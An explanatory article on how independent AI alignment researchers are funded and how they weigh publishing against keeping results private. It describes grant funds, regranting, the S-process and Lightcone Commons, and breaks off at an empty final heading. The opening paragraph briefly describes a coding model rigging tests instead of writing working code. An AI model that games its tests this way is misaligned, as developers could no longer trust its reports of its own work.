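# How independent AI alignment researchers are funded, and how they choose between public and private research

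## Who independent alignment researchers are and who pays them

Alignment research aims to make capable AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can supervise them closely. For example, a company might reward a coding model for passing tests, and the model might learn to rig the tests instead of writing code that works. Alignment researchers study how to detect this behavior, why training produces it, and whether it gets worse as models improve. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever the effect on safety. The two are hard to separate because a model that reliably does what its users ask is also a better product.

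Independent alignment researchers work without a salaried post at the AI companies, universities and established institutes where much alignment research happens. Most live on grants, and some on fellowship stipends or gifts from individual donors.

John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) describes the life of an independent researcher who enjoys it. Wentworth was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and needed roughly a day to write each grant application. Being independent primarily meant being self-employed, with nobody assigning a problem, a method or a list of priorities. It also meant a stretch without income, since Wentworth left a data science job in late 2018 and received a first grant about a year later. Wentworth counts people who are self-employed on paper but work under a mentor on the mentor's questions as independent only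 in the narrow sense, though their finances look much the same.

An independent researcher has no employer to provide computing power. When OpenAI gave money to outside alignment research in February 2026, it described the leading AI developers as uniquely placed to do work that needs large-scale computing and advanced models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The lack of computing power has little effect on theoretical work but greatly limits experiments on the largest models. Independent researchers also have no legal department to respond if a company objects to a finding about its product. An AI company can stop an employee from publishing a result, whereas an independent researcher usually decides alone whether to publish.

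### Why people work this way

Some have an agenda that no institution hosts. Wentworth argues that alignment has no settled paradigm, with researchers disagreeing about both the answers and how to pose the questions. The field therefore needs people who are not committed to existing organisations' strategies, and a self-employed researcher is free to start from somewhere else. This seems right, but the same lack of agreement makes it hard for an outsider to tell an original researcher from a confused one. Wentworth accepts this drawback, saying that independent researchers must put a great deal of effort into explaining how they see the problem, partly because they won't get paid otherwise.

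Others want distance from a company's priorities. OpenAI acknowledges that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", as quoted in Business Today. OpenAI has some reason to say this because it funds outside researchers, but the point is hard to dispute. A firm with products to ship will favour safety work that helps with those products, and has less use for research that matters only if today's training methods stop working.

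Some people are independent because they have no job offer. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship placing junior researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its report suggests that organisations lack senior people who can supervise, so even those with money to spare hire only candidates who need very little supervision. They identify such candidates mainly by having worked with them or by asking a trusted colleague who has, and they give less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. The report is a synthesis of impressions without statistics, but if it is roughly right, a capable person whom nobody in the field has worked with will struggle to get hired, and a year of working alone will do little to change that.

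People who run or found organisations tend to see independent research as second-best. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, has written that the programme accepts about 15% of applicants and turns away many very proficient researchers and engineers, for whom independent research would be a worse option than joining MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called it a temporary solution for a small subset of people in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). Hobbhahn says that almost nobody with a family or an existing career will take the risk, so the people who do are an unusual group. Both were arguing for an alternative, Kidd for a fellowship and Hobbhahn for new organisations, but the point about families is plausible regardless.

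It is unclear how many independent alignment researchers there are. Kidd puts AI safety as a whole, of which alignment research is one part, at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. Nobody seems to have published a count of the independents among them, perhaps because the natural way to measure the field is to add up the staff of its organisations, which misses anyone who works outside one. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* (2025) reports that when MATS staff followed up with 18 scholars about five months after an extended fellowship ended, six were pursuing independent research and three had no job. This small sample from one selective programme tells us little about the wider field, but it fits the idea that independent work is often a stage between a fellowship and a job. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of grants to individuals, made 100 to 200 grants a year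 until 2024. A population in the hundreds therefore seems more likely than one in the thousands, but this is a guess.

### The funders in 2026

The fullest public list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is a website where people post funding proposals publicly and donors choose which to fund, so it appears in its own list. The amounts below come from the bulletin and are in US dollars.

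| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Way in for an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Themed calls, largely for programmes, events and new organisations |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | None for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Occasional calls, none open |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | By email; most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Takes no unsolicited requests |
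| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Open, but grants go mainly to organisations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Open, including to individuals |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | None |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | None open; favours academic research |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Open; aimed at individuals and new projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | Open to individuals and young organisations |
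| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Open; proposals are public |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Open to individuals and small projects |

The last row lists the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026. The 2025 figure in that row is for the old fund.

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, but this total is rough. It counts some money twice, since Coefficient funds BlueDot, for example, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Many entries are also best guesses from public information. Manifund's table lists Longview as directing $60 million in 2025, while the accompanying notes give more than $75 million. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, the notes cite an estimate from a database that itemises only 9% of the giving it attributes to the fund.

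Coefficient's $1 billion is more than half of the total, but it is probably too high as a figure for AI safety because it covers all catastrophic risks. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient will give away about $2 billion in total in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities. The remaining billion also has to pay for Coefficient's other causes, so the number in the table looks more like a ceiling. The 2025 figure, however, may be too low. It matches the grants in Coefficient's public database, and Manifund found that some very large 2026 grants, including one of $160 million, never appeared there.

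The funders in the table draw on a smaller number of donors. Coefficient, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune comes from Facebook. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied the other $34 million. Both men also fund Lightcone Commons, which, like the Survival and Flourishing Fund, merges several evaluators' priorities and several donors' budgets into one set of grants. Austin Chen (2026), the founder of Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both men's wealth is now heavily tied up in AI.

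Very little of the money is open to a person applying alone. BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund are the four funds in the table that aim chiefly at individuals and small projects. Together they expect to give about $33 million in 2026, less than 2% of the total. Leaving out Coefficient, whose figure is in doubt, raises the share only to about 4%. Including Lightcone Commons would more than double the $33 million. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that any individual may apply, but individuals compete there with established nonprofits and companies. Even the $33 million overstates support for independent alignment research, because BlueDot also pays for biosecurity projects and travel, and GTR's money may go towards building up an organisation over several years.

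Typical grant sizes differ just as sharply. Coefficient's 232 listed grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000. A grantmaker needs some hours to assess an unfamiliar applicant, whether the request is for $10,000 or $10 million, which is presumably why large foundations leave small grants to others. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its grant programme for career changers to BlueDot.

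The 2% understates what individuals eventually receive, because large foundations also pay intermediaries, which then pay people. MATS Research thanks Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for the donations that keep its fellowships running. An independent researcher may therefore live on Moskovitz's money without ever having contacted Coefficient. Independent researchers usually cannot ask the largest funders directly, so their chances of funding depend a good deal on what intermediaries and small funds can see of their work.

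### Results that may be better unseen

Researchers deciding whether to publish often discuss information hazards, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as risks that arise from spreading true information. The genome of a lethal virus is an example, because someone could use an accurate copy to rebuild the virus.

Writers on alignment forums coined a narrower word, exfohazard, for information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous if other people learn it. For example, a bank clerk can safely know that the vault alarm fails on Sundays, but it would be dangerous to mention it in a bar. In AI, an example would be a researcher's discovery of a cheap way to train much stronger models.

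A capabilities externality is the unintended help that a piece of safety research gives to building more capable AI. For example, a researcher studying the inside of a language model to detect deception might notice that a large part of the network does nothing useful. A developer who reads the resulting paper could remove that part and use the savings to train a bigger model. The safety finding may still be valuable enough to justify publishing. Researchers disagree about how often such cases arise and how much they matter.

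Salaried researchers decide whether to publish mostly on the basis of conscience and company policy, but independent researchers also have to think about paying rent. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Oliver Habryka, who launched Lightcone Commons, says that applicants have every incentive to oversell themselves and that information about them is scattered across the internet. Funders therefore look for work they can read. Wentworth, summarising Habryka's account of how the Long-Term Future Fund chose, wrote that applicants could win an alignment grant with an unusually clear application, a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted, or visible writing online. Newcomers rarely have the first two, so Wentworth told them to write in public and to explain their strategy and reasons as well as their results.

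That advice is sensible for researchers whose results are safe to share. But a researcher on a year-long grant may conclude that their best finding would advance capabilities more than safety. Publishing it would make for a strong next application. If they keep it private, the funder sees little output from the year and can't easily tell them from someone who found nothing.

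## Small grants that individuals apply for

A funder who knows a researcher well and can read unpublished drafts has the best chance of telling whether the researcher kept a finding private or found nothing. The oldest way of paying individual alignment researchers was a little like this, in that a patron who understood the subject picked a few people and paid them for some months. Funds with application forms later paid far more people, but their grantmakers knew each of them less well.

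### Personal patrons

In *Funding for alignment research* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered individuals $10,000 a month for one to twelve months of full-time work. He planned to give out about $120,000 that year, enough to fund one person for all twelve months. An application could be as short as a paragraph. It had to describe the research, the length of funding the applicant wanted, and any evidence that the applicant could do the work, such as papers, code, blog posts or thoughtful comments on other people's posts. A nonprofit would probably pay the recipients as contractors.

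Christiano acknowledged that the process was neither thorough nor accountable to anyone. Topics Christiano already understood had an advantage because they were easiest to assess. Recipients did not have to follow a roadmap, since Christiano thought roadmaps were often unhelpful for open-ended research. The terms did not require recipients to publish, but did call for work that would advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general.

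Researchers could also renew a grant by selling some of the credit for their work. At the end of the grant, a researcher could ask how much Christiano would have paid for the finished work in hindsight, then sell up to half of the credit at that valuation. In Christiano's example, Alice receives $60,000 for six months and produces work that he values at $300,000. She sells 30% of the credit for $90,000 and continues for another six months. Only the patron has to see the results, so in principle a researcher could earn a renewal with work that nobody else reads.

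*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is an account by someone who lived on funding from Christiano for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. The recipient had settled on $5,000 a month, which sounds like a lot to a student but not to a software developer. It had to cover social insurance, time off for accounting, and savings for periods without income. Christiano did not renew the funding, and the recipient thought the results had not been good enough to compel him to. The Long-Term Future Fund then rejected the recipient's application. The recipient lived in southern Japan, far from other alignment researchers, and had not built strong enough relationships with people who could have vouched for the work.

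In hindsight, the recipient thought their biggest mistake was chasing results from the start instead of first studying machine learning. A nine-month grant makes that mistake easy to make because the next funding decision is always soon. Christiano later noted in the 2017 document that the grants had stopped.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled money from many donors, and a small committee gave it away as grants. It began in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) founded. CEA is a charity that promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

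An early call for applications, *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, sought individuals and small teams who needed more than $10,000 but less than the roughly $100,000 it said existing grantmakers usually gave. One of its examples was spending a few months researching an open alignment problem and publishing the results as a few blog posts or videos. *Major Donation* (2019) reports that a single donation in February 2019 brought the fund's available money to about $1.2 million, more than it had ever given away in total. The grants that followed included $30,000 for "Independent AI Safety thinking" with tools from type theory and category theory. EA Funds' grant report *August 2019* (2019) lists it alongside grants for a PhD and a note-taking app.

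By the time it closed in August 2026, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. One of its managers estimated in late 2024 that $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years of work, at a typical stipend of $100,000 a year. At that rate, the average grant would have paid for about five months of work, and the full $35 million would have supported just under 40 people throughout the fund's nine years. The fund must have supported fewer independent alignment researchers than that at a time, since it also paid organisations and people working on other risks.

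The applicant filled in a form, which takes less than an hour according to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*. The fund's chair assigned the application to a manager, who read it, checked references and often wrote back with questions. Other managers could then vote, though by 2023 most applications got a review from one manager and a second look from the chair. If the fund recommended a grant, the charity that hosted the fund checked the recommendation for legal compliance and asked the applicant for documents before paying. A recipient who wanted to continue after the grant ended had to apply again, and a different manager might read the report on the first year's work.

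The fund's managers generally worked on it for three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, which Asya Bergal (2023) wrote on stepping down as chair. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and funded 34 of them, or about 16%. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received four times as many, 878, and funded 263, or 30%. Six managers working six hours a week each would have had roughly two hours for each application, including the ones they rejected.

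Two hours is not long to judge a research plan in a field without agreed methods. A former manager, replying to Bergal, said that managers relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. This fits the experience of Christiano's recipient in Japan. It also suggests that the committee had lost some of the patron's advantage, because managers could still read a stranger's unpublished draft but had little time to do so.

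The fund also became harder for outsiders to learn from. Its managers used to publish their reasoning. EA Funds' grant report *April 2019* (2019), for example, explains why one of them wanted to give $30,000 to an independent researcher studying safety in biological complex systems. As chair, Bergal stopped requiring these write-ups and moved to a database of grants, because she preferred to spend the time making more good grants. This was probably the right choice since the managers had so little time, but newcomers lost one of the few ways to find out what the managers valued.

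### Slow decisions and the managers' replies

In 2021, John Wentworth gave a cheerful description of living on grants, with about $90,000 a year and a day's work per application. Decisions typically arrived in about a month, and the fund complained that it had too few good projects to spend its money on. Wentworth guessed that most applicants got funding if they could clearly say what the most important problems in alignment were and how they would solve them. But *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* suggests that newcomers might need a few months of reading and public writing before they apply.

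Around that time EA Funds promised applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund a decision within six weeks, and typically within three, but it did not keep this up. Bergal reported a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history, which was raised by a few very long waits. One person complained publicly of a four-month wait and unanswered emails.

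Bergal apologised, accepted a fair share of the blame, and pointed to two causes. In 2021 the fund had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. This brought in projects no other funder would have seen, but it gave part-time managers a stream of separate deadlines. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founders had been major donors to AI safety, so more people applied to the fund just as money grew scarce and each decision became harder.

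Some of the managers' defenders thought the complaints were unfair. Someone with long experience of raising money for ordinary nonprofits guessed that 80% of foundations take longer than two months. This may well be true, but a nonprofit usually has other income while it waits, and a person whose last grant has run out may not.

JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support and closed it after a long wait for a funding decision, argued that the fund should hold fixed rounds and set decision dates it could easily meet. Hepburn thought predictability mattered more than speed. In Hepburn's view, an applicant who expects an answer in 90 days and gets it in 85 is better off than one who expects it in 30 and gets it in 35. Publishing the median response time doesn't help much, because an applicant still waiting on day 35 can't tell whether to send a reminder.

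Hepburn also thought that funders should treat renewals differently from first applications. A researcher whose renewal is rejected after a year of working on a grant loses a job, and may never have spoken to whoever made the decision. Several people told Hepburn that they had received grants but found the process so unpleasant that they never applied again, and some had left the field. People who had a bad time were the most likely to contact Hepburn, so their accounts are weak evidence of how common the experience was. Applicants who filled in the EA Funds feedback form in 2023 rated the processing time at 4.58 out of 5, although the managers could not say how many applicants had filled it in.

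A fund manager replied to Hepburn that many of the most valuable grants needed a quick answer, and that some applications took much longer to assess than others. Fixed rounds would make applicants with simple requests wait needlessly and force the fund to reject good projects it had not had time to understand. This is a fair objection to rounds, but it doesn't answer Hepburn's main point, because a fund that accepts applications all year can still give each applicant a generous deadline for its decision and meet it.

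The fund eventually tried rounds again. It set an application deadline of 15 February 2025, promised decisions by 31 March, and expected to pay out most of the money by the end of April (Linch, calebp and Habryka, 2024, *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*). Urgent applicants could use a faster route with a higher bar. For a while, the application form ruled out grants that ran past 31 August 2025, so somebody paid at the end of April would have had only four months of funding. The managers lifted this limit a few days before the deadline.

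By then the delays had as much to do with the host charity as with the managers. Effective Ventures, which had hosted both EA Funds and CEA, was winding down, and the two were about to merge and leave it. For the move, EA Funds stopped processing payments throughout June and July 2025. Managers could still assess applications, but *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July* (2025) warned that successful applicants who had not submitted their documents by 10 June would have to wait until August. Individuals then had to wait even longer, because EA Funds was giving priority to registered charities. Its *Evaluation Process Update* cited "operational reasons" and asked everyone else to allow extra time. The same page still said that EA Funds usually made grants within 21 days.

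### Why the fund closed

Funding an individual takes a charity more legal work than funding another charity. Another charity already has a duty to spend the money on charitable purposes, but when the recipient is an individual, the funder has to satisfy itself that the work qualifies, often under another country's laws. EA Funds was poorly staffed for this. According to *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025), it handled more than $10 million a year with two full-time employees, and most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors.

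Caleb Parikh (2026), who led the fund at the end, gives this friction as one of the main reasons for stopping in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Parikh says that most of the fund's grants caused CEA no difficulty, but that many of the most exciting ones were unusual, such as grants to individuals, to companies, or for work close to politics. These took disproportionate time and exposed CEA to legal and reputational risk. Parikh had begun to choose which grants to consider partly by what CEA could handle, and thinks CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it.

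Other reasons were that many more funders now make small grants in AI safety than in 2017, and that the managers had other work they thought was more useful. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just launched Lightcone Commons.

Parikh also doubts that full-time grantmaking suits people who want to understand the field deeply, since it leaves them little time for research or for running anything. In *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, the new director of EA Funds, Loïc Watine (2026), had conceded in April that some applicants waited too long, and concluded that every fund needed full-time leadership. The two views are compatible because they address different problems. Full-time staff will probably answer faster and more reliably, while working researchers are more likely to see the value of a strange idea that its author has explained badly or barely published. Bergal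 had tried hiring weaker evaluators to reduce the workload, but found that checking their judgement created more work.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. Parikh set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. This money was to go out mainly through Lightcone Commons, where former managers could still have a say. Lightcone Commons agreed to waive its usual fees of 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. The remaining $0.9 million or so went to a new fund.

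### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund is the Transformative AI Fund, also part of EA Funds. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and was hiring a second full-time grantmaker when it launched. Grants are usually $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Individuals can apply at any time and do not need an introduction. The fund publishes its grants by default, with an exception for work that requires privacy.

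The fund says it tolerates failure, expecting most grants to achieve little or nothing and hoping that a few great successes will justify the rest. This should help researchers with risky ideas, but it would help them much less if the fund refused a second grant to everyone whose first year went badly, which it could do while still accepting that most grants fail.

An independent researcher might worry more about the fund's focus on new organisations. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the 2026 launch announcement, argues that the field has many fellowships and courses but too few organisations, and that a great deal of new money will soon need recipients. The team therefore hopes that small early grants will encourage people to found organisations. Individuals can still apply, and the announcement acknowledges that they need money to live on while they wait for a decision,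 but the fund is not quite aimed at someone who wants to spend years working alone on theory.

The fund started with about $1 million in seed money and was trying to raise several times more. At the old fund's rate, $1 million pays for ten person-years, or around two dozen grants of the old average size. The new fund promised quick and reliable replies but declined to give a number of days until it was confident it could meet it, and warned that the first few months would be slower. This seems wise given the old fund's broken promises, although it leaves early applicants with the same uncertainty that Hepburn complained about. The team planned to report its response times every quarter, starting before the end of 2026.

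### What a year of independent research costs

Some donors give only to registered charities, often for tax reasons. A researcher can still take their money through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the grant, checks that the work fits its charitable purpose, keeps the accounts and pays the researcher. Sponsors usually keep a percentage of the grant, commonly 5% to 10%. The Long-Term Future Fund itself had a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, through EA Funds. A sponsor's troubles can delay payments to people who had no part in them, as in the two-month halt in 2025.

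A small American grantmaker explains in *Do I have to pay taxes on grant funds I receive?* that a grant to a sponsored project is not taxable, while a stipend paid directly to an individual is. Any money the sponsor then passes on to a researcher as pay is still taxable income. Rules differ in other countries. One recipient in Britain files as a self-employed contractor, and one in Brazil consulted a tax lawyer and found that the grant was exempt.

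The budget below is a made-up example for a researcher who works alone in an American city on theory and small experiments, and whose sponsor charges fees at the high end of the range.

| Item | Cost for one year |
|---|---|
| Living costs, including health insurance | $54,000 |
| Income and self-employment tax (28% of $75,000 in pay) | $21,000 |
| Computing power and software | $9,000 |
| Desk, equipment and travel | $6,000 |
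| Sponsor's fee (10% of the whole grant) | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$100,000** |

The researcher has $4,500 a month to live on, a little over half the grant's monthly amount. If a funder pays directly, without a sponsor, the total falls to $90,000. The $9,000 computing budget is small. At $3 an hour, it covers 3,000 hours on one powerful chip, or about four months of continuous use. That is enough to study small models, but not to train anything close to the leading ones.

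The total matches the old fund's figure of $100,000 per person-year and is well within the new fund's usual range. An average Long-Term Future Fund grant would have covered about five months of the budget, which includes nothing for a pension or for any gap before the next grant.

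## Funds that pool or delegate judgement

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund knew AI safety well but had only about two hours for each application. A donor who made a fortune in software or finance usually knows much less about alignment and has less time, so they can support individual researchers only by relying on someone else's judgement. In regranting, the donor gives a budget to someone who knows the field, who then grants it to others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons instead combine many people's priorities using a method called the S-process.

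### Regranting

Manifund, the website for public funding proposals, has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. Regrantors choose from the proposals on the site or ask someone to post one. They don't need a committee's agreement, so money can go out within days. Anyone can read the proposal, the amount and the regrantor's comments. Most regrantors have other jobs in AI safety, because Manifund mostly avoids inviting people who already make grants for a living.

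Manifund's dashboard *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants totalling $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026, an average of about $14,000 each. Since 2023, 22 regrantors have given away $5.1 million. By Manifund's count, donors across the whole site gave about $7 million to some 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, compared with $6 million in all of 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund accounts for about $2.8 million of the 2026 figure.

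Joseph Bloom, one of the programme's early recipients, had been working independently for six months when regrantors gave him $25,000 in July 2023. The money paid for another six months, which Bloom used to release a software library for studying the insides of language models. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* also describes Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who was about to spend his time applying for jobs. A regrantor paid $7,200 for him to do five weeks of research instead, and a year later Long founded an organisation that has since raised more than $2 million.

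Manifund's boldest claim is about $143,000 that helped start the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, enough to repay the whole regranting budget to date. But a large later grant mainly shows that another funder was convinced, and Manifund picked its examples with hindsight in a post that asked for donations. Bloom's case is more persuasive because the money paid for specific work that other researchers now use.

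The 2025 programme was less focused on individuals than these stories suggest. The five best-funded projects received about $865,000, more than two-fifths of the total. Four were organisations and the fifth was a feature film. Five regrantors gave $365,000 to Forethought, a group that studies how the world should handle superintelligent AI. A regrantor with little spare time will find it easier to give $50,000 to a well-respected group than to vet ten strangers, but other funders can find Forethought too.

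Manifund tells donors who would rather hire professionals that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Someone with wide contacts knows of a few excellent opportunities, and a programme can add more such people faster than a foundation can hire and train staff. The argument is plausible as long as each regrantor's budget stays small. For 2026 Manifund hoped to raise $5 million, enough to start 15 proven regrantors on $200,000 each and 20 others on $50,000 each. It asks donors to contribute 5% towards its own costs.

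Manifund also handles paperwork. Its *Why self-fund your regranting* points out that many good regrants go to people without their own charity, including independent researchers. A donor who wanted to pay them directly from a charitable giving account would first have to wait for them to find a fiscal sponsor.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised grants since 2019, mostly with Jaan Tallinn's money. It relies on part-time evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, and on software that combines their views. Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. For each application, a recommender draws a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant has already received. The curves usually slope downwards, because a researcher's first $50,000 may make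 it possible to quit a job, while the fifth $50,000 probably changes much less.

Suppose a recommender has $80,000 to divide between two researchers, Alice and Bob. The recommender scores the first dollar to Alice at 10 and the first dollar to Bob at 6, and each score falls by one point for every $10,000 that person receives. The first $40,000 goes to Alice, after which another dollar to either researcher scores 6. They share the remaining $40,000 equally, so Alice ends up with $60,000 and Bob with $20,000.

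When there are several recommenders, the software takes turns spending some of each one's budget on whatever that recommender now values most, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained in an earlier round. If somebody else has already covered Alice's living costs, a recommender who likes both researchers will move on to Bob. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to determine how much money each one directs. The S in "S-process" stands for simulation, because he can try many ways of dividing the money before he settles on one. He can also adjust the final amounts.

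An unusual project therefore needs only one enthusiastic recommender with some budget, whereas a voting committee might reject it. In 2025 the fund ran three parallel groups of recommenders, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, got $200,000 from the Freedom track and nothing from the other two.

Few individuals receive money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the amounts can be large. The 2025 list names three people as recipients: John Wentworth ($258,000), David Lorell ($230,000) and James Payor ($202,000). Together they account for 2% of the $34.3 million that the fund recommended that year. Each amount would cover at least two years at the Long-Term Future Fund's typical $100,000 a year. Anyone seeking a charitable grant needs charity status or a fiscal sponsor before applying. By default, recipients must also release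 their intellectual property openly, with exceptions for cases such as tamper-detecting hardware that publication would weaken. That default suits most researchers, but it is a poor fit for someone who expects to find things that should stay private.

### Too many applications

In 2026 the fund's main round recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants, far above its estimate of $14 million to $28 million. The recommenders' time did not grow in proportion. One of them complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the required tasks took much longer than the 30 hours the organisers had asked for. The applications were so long that this recommender thought they had not read any in full, and recommenders often worked from AI summaries.

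The curves also caused problems. One experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them when a colleague objected. Someone who believed they were that recommender replied that the figure had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism. The method turns opinions into exact sums, but those sums are only as reliable as the curves, and people who draw curves once a year may not notice what theirs imply.

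Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company behind the fund, replied that recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 applications but form opinions on only 50. The expected 30 hours would allow at most 36 minutes for each of those 50, even with no time spent on skimming or meetings. Ashkie also warned that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would take attention away from careful ones. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, thought the specific criticisms were valid but still viewed the process favourably. He had sometimes spent several times the expected 30 hours and still felt short of time.

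### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, had already tried a lighter version of the S-process in its 2023 Lightspeed Grants programme. The application was meant to take one to two hours. About five evaluators read the applications, and Tallinn was again the main donor, according to Lightcone's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*.

Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It opens the method to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Applicants must describe the work, how they would use the money, the people involved and the logistics. Individuals can apply without a fiscal sponsor, because the platform checks whether their work counts as charitable and sponsors them if it does. Habryka warned that sending money to Russia or India was close to impossible. After an applicant in India suggested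 paying researchers there for services instead of giving them grants, he agreed to look into it.

Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them and say how much each should receive before the next becomes equally attractive. They don't know in advance how much money they will direct. Donors can rank projects in the same way, rank evaluators, or do both. For example, a donor might follow one evaluator's list for the first $1 million and then divide further money between that evaluator and another.

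If several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor has $10 million and would fund a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would fund it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the rest.

| Part of the grant | Donor with $10M | Donor with $5M |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $66,700 | $33,300 |
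| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$66,700** | **$83,300** |

The poorer donor pays more because they want the project to be bigger. The rule also gives the richer donor a reason to cheat. If that donor left the project off their list, the other would pay the full $150,000, and the richer donor would have $66,700 to spend elsewhere. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system to some extent, but says they can't do it without making it obvious. This should deter donors who meet every few months and can see one another's choices, but it would be a less reliable deterrent among hundreds of donors who don't know each other.

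At the end of a round, each donor has to approve their final allocation, and if one donor changes theirs, the others may respond. Donors then have two months to pay, and Habryka bars anyone who misses the deadline from future rounds.

A $100,000 grant that follows an evaluator's advice costs donors $105,000, including $3,000 (3%) for the platform and $2,000 (2%) for the evaluator. Donors who move large sums pay lower fees.

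### The first round

Habryka's tentative list of donors for the first round totalled about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Two anonymous donors together offered at least $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which some of the same people run, put in about $2 million each. Two smaller donors made up the rest.

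The round grew after that. By 1 November 2026 Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million, but it had not published a list of recipients or a final total. The donors seem to have made their decisions, since Manifold Markets, a company that runs prediction markets, announced that day that they had agreed to give it $275,000. Until a full list appears, outsiders cannot tell how much went to individuals.

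### Paying people before the round ends

A researcher with two months of savings can't wait for a six-month funding round to finish, so both systems let chosen people make grants on their own judgement in the meantime.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to make what it calls speculation grants. Most recipients get their money within a month of approval. The fund counts the grant towards whatever the recommenders later award. Wentworth, for instance, had a speculation grant of $200,000 in 2025, so the final recommendation of $258,000 added $58,000. Payor's speculation grant was $210,000, slightly more than the recommenders eventually supported, and the fund treated the difference as extra money.

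A speculation grant is also the normal way into the main round. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. This keeps the number of applications down, but a researcher has to convince one of about 40 people before most recommenders will look at their work.

Lightcone Commons drops this requirement. Its grantors make early payments, called direct grants, and can be reimbursed from later awards. If a grantor gives a researcher $10,000 and the researcher wins $50,000 in the next round, $10,000 of the award goes back to the grantor's budget and the researcher receives the other $40,000. If the researcher wins nothing, they keep the $10,000 and the grantor has less to give next time, although donors may partly refill the budget for a near miss. This gives grantors a reason to back people they expect evaluators to like. A grantor who backs valuable work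 that evaluators can't see will run out of money unless a donor provides more.

Early funding can also protect a recipient if the funder later withdraws support. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its new recommendation for Wentworth, citing public statements that it found objectionable and contrary to its values, but it had already paid out an earlier speculation grant.

### Waiting times

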